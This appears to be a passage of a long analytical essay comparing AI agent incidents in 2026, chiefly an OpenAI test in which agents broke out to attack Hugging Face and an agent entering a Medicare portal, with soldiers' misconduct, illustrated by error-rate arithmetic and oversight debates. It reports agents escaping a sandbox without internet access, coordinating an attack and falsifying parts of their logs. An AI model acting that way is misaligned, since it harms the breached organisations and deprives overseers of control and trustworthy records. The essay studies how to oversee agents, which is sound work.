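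If the test's impossible tasks and missing safeguards explain most of what happened, the danger is largely confined to the laboratory. But the models may have learned to treat limits as obstacles to get around, in which case they could behave the same way in products people use. The evidence is mixed. ChatGPT's usual instructions greatly reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's experiments, but about one in twenty of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

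Outside critics put more weight on OpenAI's decisions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the computer security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. This criticism is largely right. The agents tried to get out because of their training and the impossible tasks, but OpenAI's managers chose to run the test without monitors and to restart it two days after finding a serious intrusion. The managers had not authorised anything like the attack, unlike the officials whose approvals contributed to some of the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Their fault was closer to that of the commanders who received reports of trouble in the prisons and did too little.

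Nobody independent has yet examined those decisions in full. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. METR has called for independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary.

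Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for the investigation. OpenAI had asked for one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how that behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded.

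## What the cases share, and how AI agents differ from soldiers

The table puts the four test questions to the main cases.

| Case | Who acted, and on whose orders | Route to the strategic level | What changed | Without the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib, 2003 | Guards, partly following methods that officials had approved | Photographs exposed a policy | The law on interrogation, but not the war | A later or weaker law, and much the same war |
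| Checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan | Soldiers, mostly under their rules | Local hostility | Somewhat more attacks | Much the same wars |
| Death of Nicola Calipari, 2005 | A soldier at a roadblock, under disputed rules | An ally's consent | Italy announced a withdrawal | Italy would very likely have left in 2006 anyway |
| My Lai, 1968 | Soldiers with orders to destroy a hamlet | A reporter exposed it | No strategic change | The same withdrawal |
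| Mahmudiyah, 2006, and Panjwai, 2012 | Soldiers who broke their rules | The host government's consent | At most, an Afghan deal on night raids | Much the same wars |
| Haditha, 2005, and Nisour Square, 2007 | Marines and security contractors, without orders to kill civilians | The host government's consent | Contractors lost immunity and Blackwater its business in Iraq; Iraq refused immunity to US trainers in 2011 | Contractors would probably have kept more protection; the trainers might have left anyway |
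| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | Two Soviet generals, against orders | Washington took the shot for Moscow's decision | Khrushchev probably settled sooner | Much the same bargain, perhaps days later |
| U-2 over Siberia and submarine B-59, 1962 | A lost pilot, and a captain who may have panicked | A possible misreading by the other side | Nothing | No difference |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | A car following its engineers' rule | A regulator's consent | California suspended Cruise's permits; GM later stopped funding its robotaxis | No suspension that autumn; GM might have given up later |
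| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents, without human orders | The victim and the developer disclosed it | Developers chose to pause some training | OpenAI might have paused some weeks later |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | An AI agent, without human orders | A government's consent | A review and a planned law, but no legal change yet | Parliament would probably have questioned AI companies anyway |

No act in the table decided a war, and the worst acts did not have the largest effects. American strategy in Vietnam stayed the same after soldiers killed nearly 500 people at My Lai, while Cruise lost its permits three weeks after its car injured one woman. The clearest consequences came when the army or company needed permission from someone who was in a position to refuse it. Iraq, for example, could bargain over immunity only once the UN mandate was about to run out.

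In several cases, people higher up also made the damage worse. Officials had approved harsh methods before the guards at Abu Ghraib used them, American courts punished almost nobody for Haditha, and Cruise's staff left the dragging out of their briefings. The table cannot show how often low-level acts have strategic effects, because most of the incidents in it are famous.

The breaches by AI agents fit this pattern so far, because officials did not control any permission that OpenAI needed. But most of the evidence comes from soldiers, who act far less often than agents and are not copies of one another.

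### More actions, more errors

An error rate that an army can tolerate may be far too high for an AI service. If 150,000 soldiers each make ten decisions a day that could go badly wrong, the army makes 1.5 million such decisions a day. If one in ten million is a grave error, the army makes about one grave error a week. A service that handles a billion tasks a day at the same error rate makes 100 a day. To match the army's one a week, it would have to be nearly 700 times more reliable than the soldiers. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.

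Most grave errors have no strategic consequences, as the hundreds of little-known checkpoint shootings suggest. If one in 1,000 did, the army would have a strategic incident about once in 18 years, which is longer than most wars, while the AI service would have one every ten days. Krulak's claim could therefore be wrong about nearly every corporal and still apply to a large AI service.

The comparison is unfair to the service in that a soldier at a roadblock holds a loaded weapon, whereas an agent summarising a document can do little harm however badly it performs. If only one task in 1,000 gives an agent the means to do grave harm, the service has one grave error every ten days, which is close to the army's rate. The result therefore depends heavily on what agents can access. It also depends on the length of their tasks, since one task can involve dozens of actions, any of which could be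 the grave error.

Agents' access will probably grow. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, cite a projection that agents will make 15 percent of day-to-day decisions at work by 2028, up from none in 2024. They warn that many uses of agents are still experimental, and such a forecast is little more than an informed guess. But even a tenth of that share would be far more decisions than any army makes.

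### What a clean record proves

Testing can show that grave errors are rare, but showing that they are rare enough takes an enormous number of tests. Suppose every task has the same chance *p* of a grave error, and errors happen independently. The chance of seeing no error in *n* tasks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no errors, a tester can reject, at 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value the tester can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this value is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

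Cruise, for example, said its cars had driven about five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. Under the rule of three, that record was compatible with one injury every 1.7 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a day would injure someone about every 17 days.

If the imaginary AI service passed a million tests without an error, its error rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 grave errors a day. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million clean tests. Showing that the service makes less than one grave error a week would take about 21 billion, as many tasks as it handles in three weeks.

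Smaller samples provide even weaker evidence. The approximation does not work for a sample as small as Feltey's four crimes, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives an upper limit of about 53 percent. Even if none of the four had changed strategy, crimes like them might still do so about half the time.

All this assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI reported that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software than without them. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means an error rate measured under one set of conditions can be off by a factor of 100 under another.

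### One flaw in every copy

The assumption that errors happen independently is also doubtful. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead others, which is called correlated failure.

Suppose a trigger, such as a faulty software update or an unfamiliar kind of file, appears on 1 percent of days and makes one task in 100,000 fail. The service still averages 100 errors a day, but it has about 10,000 on one day in a hundred and none on the others. If the errors were independent, the daily number would nearly always be between 80 and 120.

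Such a flaw can easily escape testing. A company that ran 30 million tests on one day would have a 99 percent chance of missing the trigger, and running more tests that day would not help. It might conclude from the rule of three that fewer than one task in ten million would fail, when the rate on a bad day was 100 times higher. The company would need about 300 days of testing without an error to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a trigger that appears on 1 percent of days.

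Ten thousand errors in one day are probably more likely to have a strategic effect than the same number spread over a hundred days. A regulator may get used to a hundred errors a day, as armies got used to checkpoint shootings, but it can hardly ignore ten thousand at once. However, errors that happen all at once are also easier to notice and to trace to a single cause.

Soldiers share flaws too. Every soldier at a checkpoint relied on warning shots that could make a frightened driver speed up, and interrogators carried the same harsh methods from Guantanamo to Afghanistan and Iraq. But soldiers differ enough that some refuse or object. Kennel asked for paperwork before taking prisoners' clothes, Darby handed over the photographs, and Thompson landed his helicopter at My Lai. At Hugging Face, nearly all the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack. The shared model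 explains only part of this, since the agents also encouraged each other and a few refused.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have and plays a central part in training them. The document lists scale and correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Copies of the model deal with enormous numbers of people in many settings, and copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices, so a consistent mistake adds up. Because Claude usually cannot check who is writing to it, the document suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would work best across all of them.

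That would make each choice more like writing a rule than like Corporal Hernandez's decision about one crowd. The advice is sensible given the arithmetic, but it shows what Anthropic intends rather than what its models do. Three of those models breached outside organisations in tests that began a few months after the document appeared.

### Whether people blame all AI for one system's act

People may lose trust in a company's other agents because of what one of them did. That is reasonable when the agents share a model, just as the California DMV's reasoning about Cruise's cars was reasonable. Two sets of experiments suggest that people also generalise from one AI system's failure to unrelated systems.

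*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A sample of people who worked or had trained in technology gave similar answers about a different case.

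The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In another study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other (5.60) than they rated people doing the same job (4.46), and this belief statistically accounted for most of the effect. The gap between algorithms and people nearly vanished when participants read that the algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

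These studies measured whether people expect another failure, not whether they blame anyone. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) came closer to measuring blame. Some of its American participants read about an assistant at work that deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about one that downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its whole group were to behave immorally.

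In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. The bad act raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs in general rose from 2.51 to 3.61 after an AI's bad act, while the rating for humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15 after a human's bad act. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and conclude that people judged AIs more harshly than humans.

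The study's averages support a narrower conclusion. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. But one bad example changed their view of AIs more than their view of humans. Everyone has met many humans, so one more bad one teaches them little, whereas most people have less experience of AI. The second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it which change removed the effect for humans.

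The first experiment is more relevant to the comparison with soldiers. Iraqis who saw the photographs from Abu Ghraib were judging American soldiers, or Americans, a narrower group than humanity and one to which they did not belong. The experiment found that people generalise about a narrow human group too, and the Iraqi poll of May 2004 suggests the same. The evidence therefore doesn't show that an agent's misconduct damages its group's reputation more than a soldier's does.

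People may also misjudge which failures matter. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract describing experiments in which people expected AI to struggle with the same problems as humans, and so read too much into its failures on tasks that people find easy. Cruise's car failed at such a task, since almost any driver would have checked before moving again. The failure was a good reason to doubt how the cars behaved after a collision, but a poor measure of how well they drove otherwise.

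It is less clear how much of the blame passes to the company. In both experiments by Manoli and colleagues, participants rated the malicious human as more likely to behave immorally than the malicious AI, although the paper's text on the first experiment describes the change the other way round. The paper also cites a study by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation for the same kind of harmful decision, perhaps because they looked for a human behind the machine, which would be bad for developers. But Longoni and colleagues cite research on brand scandals in which people forgave a company more readily when an algorithm had caused the harm than when an employee had.

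None of these studies tested how a government reacts when an AI system fails. Longoni and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues asked people for their opinions soon after they read a short text. A regulator with months to investigate can find out whether two systems share a model, and a developer has good reason to point out when they do not.

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems may not know who sent it. A soldier normally wears one army's uniform, but an agent's model can be trained by one company, deployed by another and given its task by a customer. Between hostile states, an accidental break-in could look like spying, much as Kennedy's advisers mistook Grechko's shot for Khrushchev's decision. None of the known breaches of 2026 led to such a mistake. Australia, whose government was the best-documented victim, is an American ally, and OpenAI told it whose agent was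 responsible.

### What outsiders see

Krulak expected cameras wherever Marines worked, but agents mostly act where nobody outside is watching. When an agent enters a server, even the owner may not notice, as with the Medicare portal.

AI agents are also largely unable to cause strategic harm by making local people hostile, as soldiers can when they kill civilians, because reading private files doesn't physically hurt anyone. Agents that control vehicles or weapons could injure or kill people, as the Cruise crash suggests, but the agents in the 2026 breaches worked only with software.

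Agents also leave much better records than soldiers. Historians are still unsure what Captain Savitsky ordered on B-59, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what many agents had written while deciding whether to take part. With good records, investigators can establish whether anyone gave an order and when a plan changed. At Abu Ghraib, that took years of inquiries.

But the records help only if they are complete and accurate. OpenAI's staff erased one message board during a repair, and some agents falsified parts of what was left. The developer also holds the logs, as the US Army held the field reports on checkpoint shootings until WikiLeaks published them.

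The developer therefore often decides when the public hears of an incident, and disclosing it late can do more damage than the incident itself. OpenAI's 83-day delay angered Australian politicians more than its agent's reading of the statistics did. Once an incident is public, it can matter in every country where people use the same model. A shooting in Tal Afar made news around the world, but it gave regulators in Sydney or Brussels no reason to fear a similar shooting at home.

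### Punishment and correction

A court martial can deter other soldiers, give victims some justice and help an army show that it did not want the crime. Putting an AI agent on trial could do none of this. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but victims may not accept that as justice. In 2011, Iraqi politicians were still complaining about unpunished killings. After a serious incident with an agent, people could direct the same anger only at the company and its staff, which might make a government more willing to revoke a permission.

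AI agents differ less from soldiers in practice, because armies often failed to punish anyone. No Marine went to prison for the Haditha killings, and many checkpoint shootings broke no rule. Penalties can also deter companies. Cruise's fines were trivial for its owner, GM, but Cruise's loss of its permits was a warning to every other robotaxi company.

Software's clearest advantage is that it is easier to correct. General Chiarelli had to change the habits of thousands of soldiers in Iraq, and each new unit had to learn them again. Cruise could send one update to all 950 of its cars. Speed makes a large difference when many errors occur close together. If the trigger in the earlier example causes 10,000 failures spread evenly over a day, stopping it after one hour limits them to about 420.

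To do that, the company has to notice the failures and know what to change. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages again within three days of its repairs in early July. A language model is also harder to repair than the rule that moved Cruise's car, because engineers usually cannot find one line to rewrite, and retraining can change the model's behaviour in situations nobody meant to affect. A bad correction reaches every copy the company runs as quickly as a good one. Copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers may never receive a correction.

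### Keeping AI to tactical tasks

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that giving AI only tactical work and leaving strategy to people would do little to contain AI's strategic effects. Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, builds on John Boyd, an American air force officer who described decisions in war as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what you observe in light of experience, culture and the wider situation. Johnson thinks AI can speed up observation but cannot orient itself, because war keeps producing situations unlike the data AI learned from.

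He does not expect the division between machine prediction and human judgement to last. Soldiers who are stressed and short of time tend to defer to a machine, which psychologists call automation bias. Commanders want faster decisions because they fear the enemy will act first. Several automated systems may also react to each other before anyone can step in, so that a small error spreads. A false alarm or mistaken target could then widen a conflict that political leaders were trying to contain, even though the machine had only a tactical job.

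Johnson overstates the case when he writes that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". Most of the cases in the table count against this, and so does one of his own examples. In 2003 the automated system of an American Patriot missile battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, its operators failed to correct the error, and a missile killed a US Navy pilot. The invasion of Iraq continued as planned.

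His reasons also apply less well to today's agents than to the narrow systems he had in mind, which recognised images or predicted an enemy's movements. He worried that machines were too rigid to cope with anything new, but the agents at Hugging Face caused trouble partly because they were inventive enough to turn a software service into a message board.

That attack still supports his conclusion. OpenAI had given the agents a purely tactical job inside a closed test, and the results contributed to a pause in training and a Senate inquiry. Limiting the task did not limit its effects, because the agents could reach systems outside the test.

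Johnson expects automation to change the corporal's job as well. Junior leaders would have to judge within seconds whether to trust a machine's advice, on top of everything Krulak already asked of them. Their superiors, with live pictures from the battlefield, would be tempted to make small decisions themselves and become "tactical generals". Junior officers would then get less practice and might be unprepared when an enemy jammed their communications. He also fears they would be less willing to object. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false.

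Longoni and colleagues' participants stopped generalising from an algorithm's failure when a person had the final say over the next one. Automation bias also makes this finding less reassuring. If that person is tired, hurried and used to agreeing with the machine, the public may feel safer even though the risk has barely fallen.

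## Tightening control or developing judgement

An army that worries about its corporals' mistakes can move decisions up to more senior officers, or it can train corporals to decide well. Krulak wanted training and trust, but within about ten years of his essay many officers were using his phrase "strategic corporal" to justify closer control. Armies have tried both approaches, but they have measured the effects of control much better than those of training. Companies that run AI agents face a similar choice between restricting what an agent may do and improving its judgement.

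### How a hopeful idea became a warning

Krulak's corporal depends on mission command, the principle that a commander states the aim and leaves the method to the subordinate. A sergeant who knows why his commander wants a certain bridge can look for another crossing if the bridge is gone. The principle works only if the commander trusts the sergeant to use that freedom well.

Feltey argues that official military guidance gradually came to treat the corporal as a threat instead of an asset. He starts with Joint Publication 3-07, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1995 for peacekeeping and other operations short of war. It put political objectives first at every level and warned that inappropriate actions by junior leaders could do political harm. Feltey believes this was the first time American doctrine linked policy directly to junior leaders' actions. But the publication came out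 four years before Krulak's essay, so its warning predates the hopeful view of the corporal that it supposedly corrupted.

Feltey puts more of the blame on a 2004 British publication about peace support operations. It said that a corporal's remark or action could reach the news and force a minister to respond, and that political and military leaders might then try to direct the lowest-level actions themselves, bypassing the commanders in between. Feltey concludes that the British had made the corporal a liability. However, the passage he quotes adds that interference from several capitals could undermine the mission, so it warns about ministers at least as much as about corporals.

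The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 is even harder to reconcile with his account. Much like Krulak, it recognised that junior leaders' decisions could have good or bad strategic consequences, and it told commanders to train their subordinates, explain their intentions clearly and trust them.

The way officers talked probably mattered more than the manuals. Feltey cites a 2007 article by Josh Manchester, who noticed that Marines now seemed to mention the strategic corporal only when warning leaders about the press. Feltey thinks Abu Ghraib caused the change, which is plausible because it replaced Krulak's invented good example with a real and terrible one. The Marine Corps still kept a positive official definition. Lovell and Baker reprint a 2009 version, in which the strategic corporal is skilled, ethical, ready to act far from his superiors, and trusted by them.

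By 2013 Karl Eikenberry, a retired general and former ambassador to Afghanistan, was asking whether commanders should warn civilian leaders that one corporal's misconduct could ruin a plan. He also wanted the commander of a theatre of war to answer for repeated failures. Such accountability gives generals a strong reason not to leave decisions to corporals.

Annis, in his article for the Modern War Institute, writes that senior leaders tend to restrict an operation because they fear a scandal, and that each level of command below them adds its own restrictions. He and Feltey both think this has badly damaged trust. A subordinate who expects his superiors to overrule him stops using his initiative, and superiors who never let him decide cannot find out how well he would have done. The reasoning is sound, but neither writer measured trust or counted the decisions that moved upward. Feltey's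 case studies instead test whether crimes by soldiers changed strategy.

### Generals who direct squads

*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes senior officers who use live video and digital maps to run small fights themselves. One four-star general was proud of having watched drone footage of a compound for two hours, ordered the strike and chosen the size of the bomb. A special operations captain recalled that a brigadier general four levels above him followed his team's hunt for an insurgent on video and radioed instructions on where to put individual soldiers.

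Singer accepts that a general knows his own intentions best and will have to answer for a bad strike. But while the general picks a bomb, nobody is making his decisions about strategy, because captains and majors can't make them for him. Like Johnson, he also fears that junior officers will get too little practice.

Generals also often see less than they think. During a battle in eastern Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because the plan placed American troops there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw several army units on his digital map with no Iraqi units near them and concluded they were idle. The army units were fighting one of the hardest battles of the invasion, against groups too small to appear on the map.

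These stories explain well how interference goes wrong, but they cannot show how common it is. Officers have long complained about such interference. According to Nextgov (2017), nineteenth-century Prussian generals grumbled about constant telegrams from headquarters.

In *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, Lamb (2020) argues that too little supervision has done far more harm than too much. His historical evidence concerns civilian leaders' supervision of American operations since the Second World War, so it does not refute Singer, whose examples are generals. GPO, the US government's publisher, adds in its description of the paper that senior officers micromanage unproductively more often than presidents and defense secretaries do. But Lamb also sees harm in leaving subordinates alone. He writes that senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan seem to have been reluctant to make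 brigades adopt tactics that had clearly worked elsewhere.

Lamb sensibly proposes that a senior leader should overrule a subordinate only when the leader's wider view lets them see a danger to the mission that the subordinate cannot. General Chiarelli's review of checkpoint shootings in Iraq fits this rule, because a private at one roadblock could not know that soldiers were killing about one civilian a day across the country. The general who chose the bomb probably broke it, since his pilots knew more about bombs than he did.

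Generals can also weaken initiative without giving any orders. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne doubts that commanders have enough attention to direct many small units. He suspects that subordinates more often restrain themselves because somebody might be watching.

### McChrystal's directive

The best evidence on control comes from Afghanistan. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the village of Garani, in Farah province, during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). US Central Command found the strikes lawful but recommended that troops put avoiding civilian casualties first when they faced no imminent threat. General McChrystal took command on 15 June and issued his tactical directive on 2 July.

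The full text is classified, but ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the parts that NATO released. They contain some firm rules:

- Troops could use air strikes, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only under a few set conditions.
- Afghan forces were to lead any entry into an Afghan house.
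- Foreign troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence.

The directive is not a pure test of tighter control, because it also left room for judgement. It let commanders protect their own troops in self-defence when they had no other effective option, and it contained a good deal of mission command. McChrystal explained that the Taliban could not defeat the foreign forces militarily, "but we can defeat ourselves". He wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and that he expected even the most junior soldiers to understand and follow his intent.

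Civilian casualties did fall. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces dropped by 28 percent in the following year, and deaths from air attacks by more than a third. A change in the amount of fighting could explain part of this fall, so they also divided the casualties that ISAF caused by the number of combat incidents. The rate halved, from about 0.04 to 0.02 casualties per incident. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of civilian casualties caused by ISAF, cites a 50 percent fall in casualties from escalation-of-force incidents after the directives.

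The directive alone probably doesn't explain the fall in the rate, which in Felter and Shapiro's data began in late May, before McChrystal had taken command. They attribute the early fall to the new emphasis on civilian casualties at headquarters, and the outcry over Garani may well have made crews more careful before anyone changed the rules. The way the rate was calculated may also have contributed. The figures are four-week averages, so if they include the Garani raid, the average would have dropped about a month after it whatever the troops did. But neither the outcry nor the averaging easily explains why the rate stayed low for the rest of 2009, so the directive probably accounts for a good part of the fall.

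Afghans did not become safer overall, as insurgent attacks and total civilian casualties both rose between mid-2009 and 2010 (Friesendorf, 2013). Insurgents had been causing about 0.15 civilian casualties per combat incident, nearly four times ISAF's rate before that rate fell. Felter and Shapiro add that limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians and probably contributed to the rise.

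### Coalition losses and layers of approval

Many soldiers believed the restraint was killing their friends. Felter and Shapiro describe a company of Rangers, elite American infantry, that came under fire from a building. One man was badly wounded, and grenades and rockets could not get through the thick walls. The company asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but headquarters refused and told it to withdraw.

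Coalition deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 520 in 2009 to about 710 in 2010, but tens of thousands more Americans arrived in that period and many of them went into Taliban strongholds, where losses would have risen under any rules. General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal in July 2010, and Christopher Kolenda write in an article reprinted by the ICRC that from 2010 to 2012, civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent and American losses in ground fighting fell by 22 percent.

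These figures show that protecting civilians and protecting troops can go together, but not that one caused the other. The comparison starts in the deadliest year of the war for the coalition, so losses were likely to fall afterwards. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* states that civilian casualties fell while troop numbers and the pace of operations were rising. But by 2012 American troops were leaving, and the United Nations attributed that year's drop in civilian deaths partly to less ground fighting. Petraeus and Kolenda are not neutral either. Petraeus commanded the force for part of the period. Kolenda had drafted McChrystal's assessment of the war and advised three of the force's commanders, according to Kolenda and Reid's *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (2016).

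When Petraeus reviewed the rules, he found them generally sound. The problem was that some commanders below him had been adding their own restrictions, much as Annis describes. *Teaching Your Enemy to Win* (Betz and Stanford-Tuck, 2019) quotes an example from the third day of the battle for Marjah, in February 2010. A Marine air controller was requesting up to forty air strikes a day and getting almost none. Each request went through five levels, including a lawyer and, finally, a general and his staff. One approval took two hours, and by then the aircraft had left for lack of fuel.

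Several levels of approval can block most requests even if no single level is very strict. Suppose each of five levels independently approves 80 percent of the requests it sees. Only about a third (0.8⁵) get through all five. If each level also takes 20 minutes, approval takes an hour and 40 minutes, and by then the men planting the bomb have probably left.

Some of the refusals at Marjah may have been right. American rockets had killed about a dozen civilians there the day before, and the air controller, who was too worried about his comrades to sleep, was not an impartial judge of the forty strikes. Still, nobody seems to have intended a system in which nearly every request was refused.

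Petraeus kept the aim but removed the extra restrictions. His directive of August 2010 forbade subordinate commanders to restrict the guidance further without his approval (CENTCOM's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) prints the released text). Troops still could not call in air strikes or artillery unless the approving commander had determined that no civilians were present, except in two cases where the troops were in danger. Civilian casualties caused by ISAF continued to fall, which suggests that the extra restrictions had added little protection.

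### What training has shown

Krulak wanted to develop junior leaders through character, lifelong professional education and the example of good leaders. He raised the required share of high school graduates among recruits from 90 to 95 percent. He also added the Crucible to recruit training. In this 54-hour exercise, recruits march more than 40 miles and solve problems as a team, with only two ready meals and six hours' sleep.

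Annis writes that constantly calling Marines to live by the Corps' values can "drastically reduce" the risk of unacceptable behaviour, but he gives no figures. He points out that the guards at Abu Ghraib were soldiers who had never had the training Krulak recommended. However, the men who killed 24 people at Haditha were Marines, and nearly all of them must have gone through the Crucible. Neither case alone can prove whether the training works. A fair test would compare similar units with and without it.

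Some officers doubted that Marines were getting much of this training. In *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare*, Marine lieutenant colonel Kennedy (2002) agreed with Krulak about the corporal's importance but argued that the Corps recruited its infantry leaders badly and trained them too little. He wrote that about half of the infantry had scored in the lower half on the armed forces' entrance test. The official standards for corporals covered only basic tasks, and battalions kept giving up training time for other duties. Kennedy wanted decision exercises to be as common as physical training, with someone evaluating each decision, and he wanted the Corps to promote only those who showed good independent judgement.

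His proposal would at least have produced evidence, because a unit that scores decisions can check whether they improve. The existing evidence is mostly about selection. Between 1966 and 1971, under Project 100,000, the American military took in men who had scored too low to qualify. They needed much more training and, according to Annis, were more than twice as likely to die in combat, partly because so many went to the infantry. This is a good reason not to lower entry standards, but it doesn't show what a course in ethics can do.

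Army researchers tested ethics training once, in a brigade in Iraq in 2007–08. In anonymous surveys, fewer soldiers admitted to mistreating civilians after the training than before it, and more were willing to report a comrade. The result is encouraging, though soldiers may simply have learned what answers their commanders wanted, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time.

A case from Helmand comes closer to Krulak's story. In January 2010 a crowd in Garmsir district, angry at a rumour that Americans had defaced a Quran, threw rocks and bricks at a line of young Marines, concussing several. None of the Marines used force, although the rules of engagement would have allowed it, according to Felter and Shapiro. The crowd went home once it learned that the Taliban had invented the rumour. In the following months the battalion was among the best in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely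 because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

The Marines made this choice under McChrystal's rules and with their own leaders beside them, so training alone does not explain it. The battalion had probably also built good relations with local people before the riot. But the rules did not require the Marines to stand still while bricks hit them, and a general on a video link could not have kept each of them calm.

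### Limiting what an AI agent can do

An AI company can give an agent narrow permissions, so that it can't reach most of what it might damage. In the imaginary service with a billion tasks a day, cutting the share of tasks that let an agent do grave harm from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would reduce grave errors from one every ten days to about one every 100 days. Narrow permissions protect people even if the agent's judgement is poor, and they apply to every copy of the agent at once. But they also make agents less useful, and they fail if agents can get around them. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test had no direct internet access, but they found a way out.

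Companies can also require a person to approve any irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records or sending money abroad, but the number of decisions makes this difficult. If a service handles a billion tasks a day and refers only one in 10,000 to a person, that is still 100,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, they would keep more than 400 people busy for eight hours without a break.

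A large company could afford 400 reviewers, or it could ask customers to approve what their own agents do. Keeping the reviewers attentive is harder. Suppose the service would otherwise make 100 grave errors a day and refers 90 of them for review. The reviewers then see more than 1,100 harmless requests for every dangerous one, so they will get used to saying yes. If they still catch 80 percent of the dangerous requests, they stop 72 errors. The other 28 still happen, because the service never referred ten of them and the reviewers approved 18. Review has then reduced grave errors by a factor of less than four, which is a real improvement, but getting down to one a week would take a factor of nearly 700.

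More levels of approval would not help much if every reviewer read the same summary, written by the same agent. They would also cause delays like those at Marjah. Few customers would wait two hours for an answer, and many would give the agent permission for everything in advance.

The company can also limit the damage through staged release, first letting a model handle a small share of the work and expanding its use if nothing goes wrong. With 1 percent of a billion daily tasks, it would need only three days to collect the 30 million error-free tasks that would indicate an error rate below one in ten million, and these would be real work instead of laboratory tests. But a three-day trial would have a 97 percent chance of missing a fault that appears on only one day in a hundred. Staged release also does not protect against accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face attack, which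 came from an internal test, mostly of an unreleased model.

Lamb's rule suggests that people's time is better spent overseeing many agents at once than approving one action after another. A company often knows no more than its agent does about a single file or command, but it can see what thousands of agents are doing. OpenAI's staff had this wider view when they traced the alarm in June and the intrusion in July, and that was the time to overrule the agents. OpenAI's newer alarms for models in training provide this kind of oversight.

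### Telling an agent what you want

Payne argued in 2015 that a machine would make mission command harder, because a commander cannot state all of his aims in advance. He may not know how many casualties he will accept for a hill until he sees the fight for it. A human subordinate can guess what he wants or ask him, but a tactical AI would have to work from goals and rules written earlier. Its fast, unexpected solutions might fit those rules but not the commander's wishes. It might, for example, have to choose between losing one friendly soldier and killing two people who are probably civilians. People already make such choices, but few could write down beforehand how they would make all of them.

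Keeping a person in the decision helps, but it slows the decision down. Payne thinks the delay is often worthwhile, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. However, he considers pausing a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines do not wait. This objection matters much less outside war. An agent about to delete a company's database has no enemy to beat, and an hour's delay seldom does much harm.

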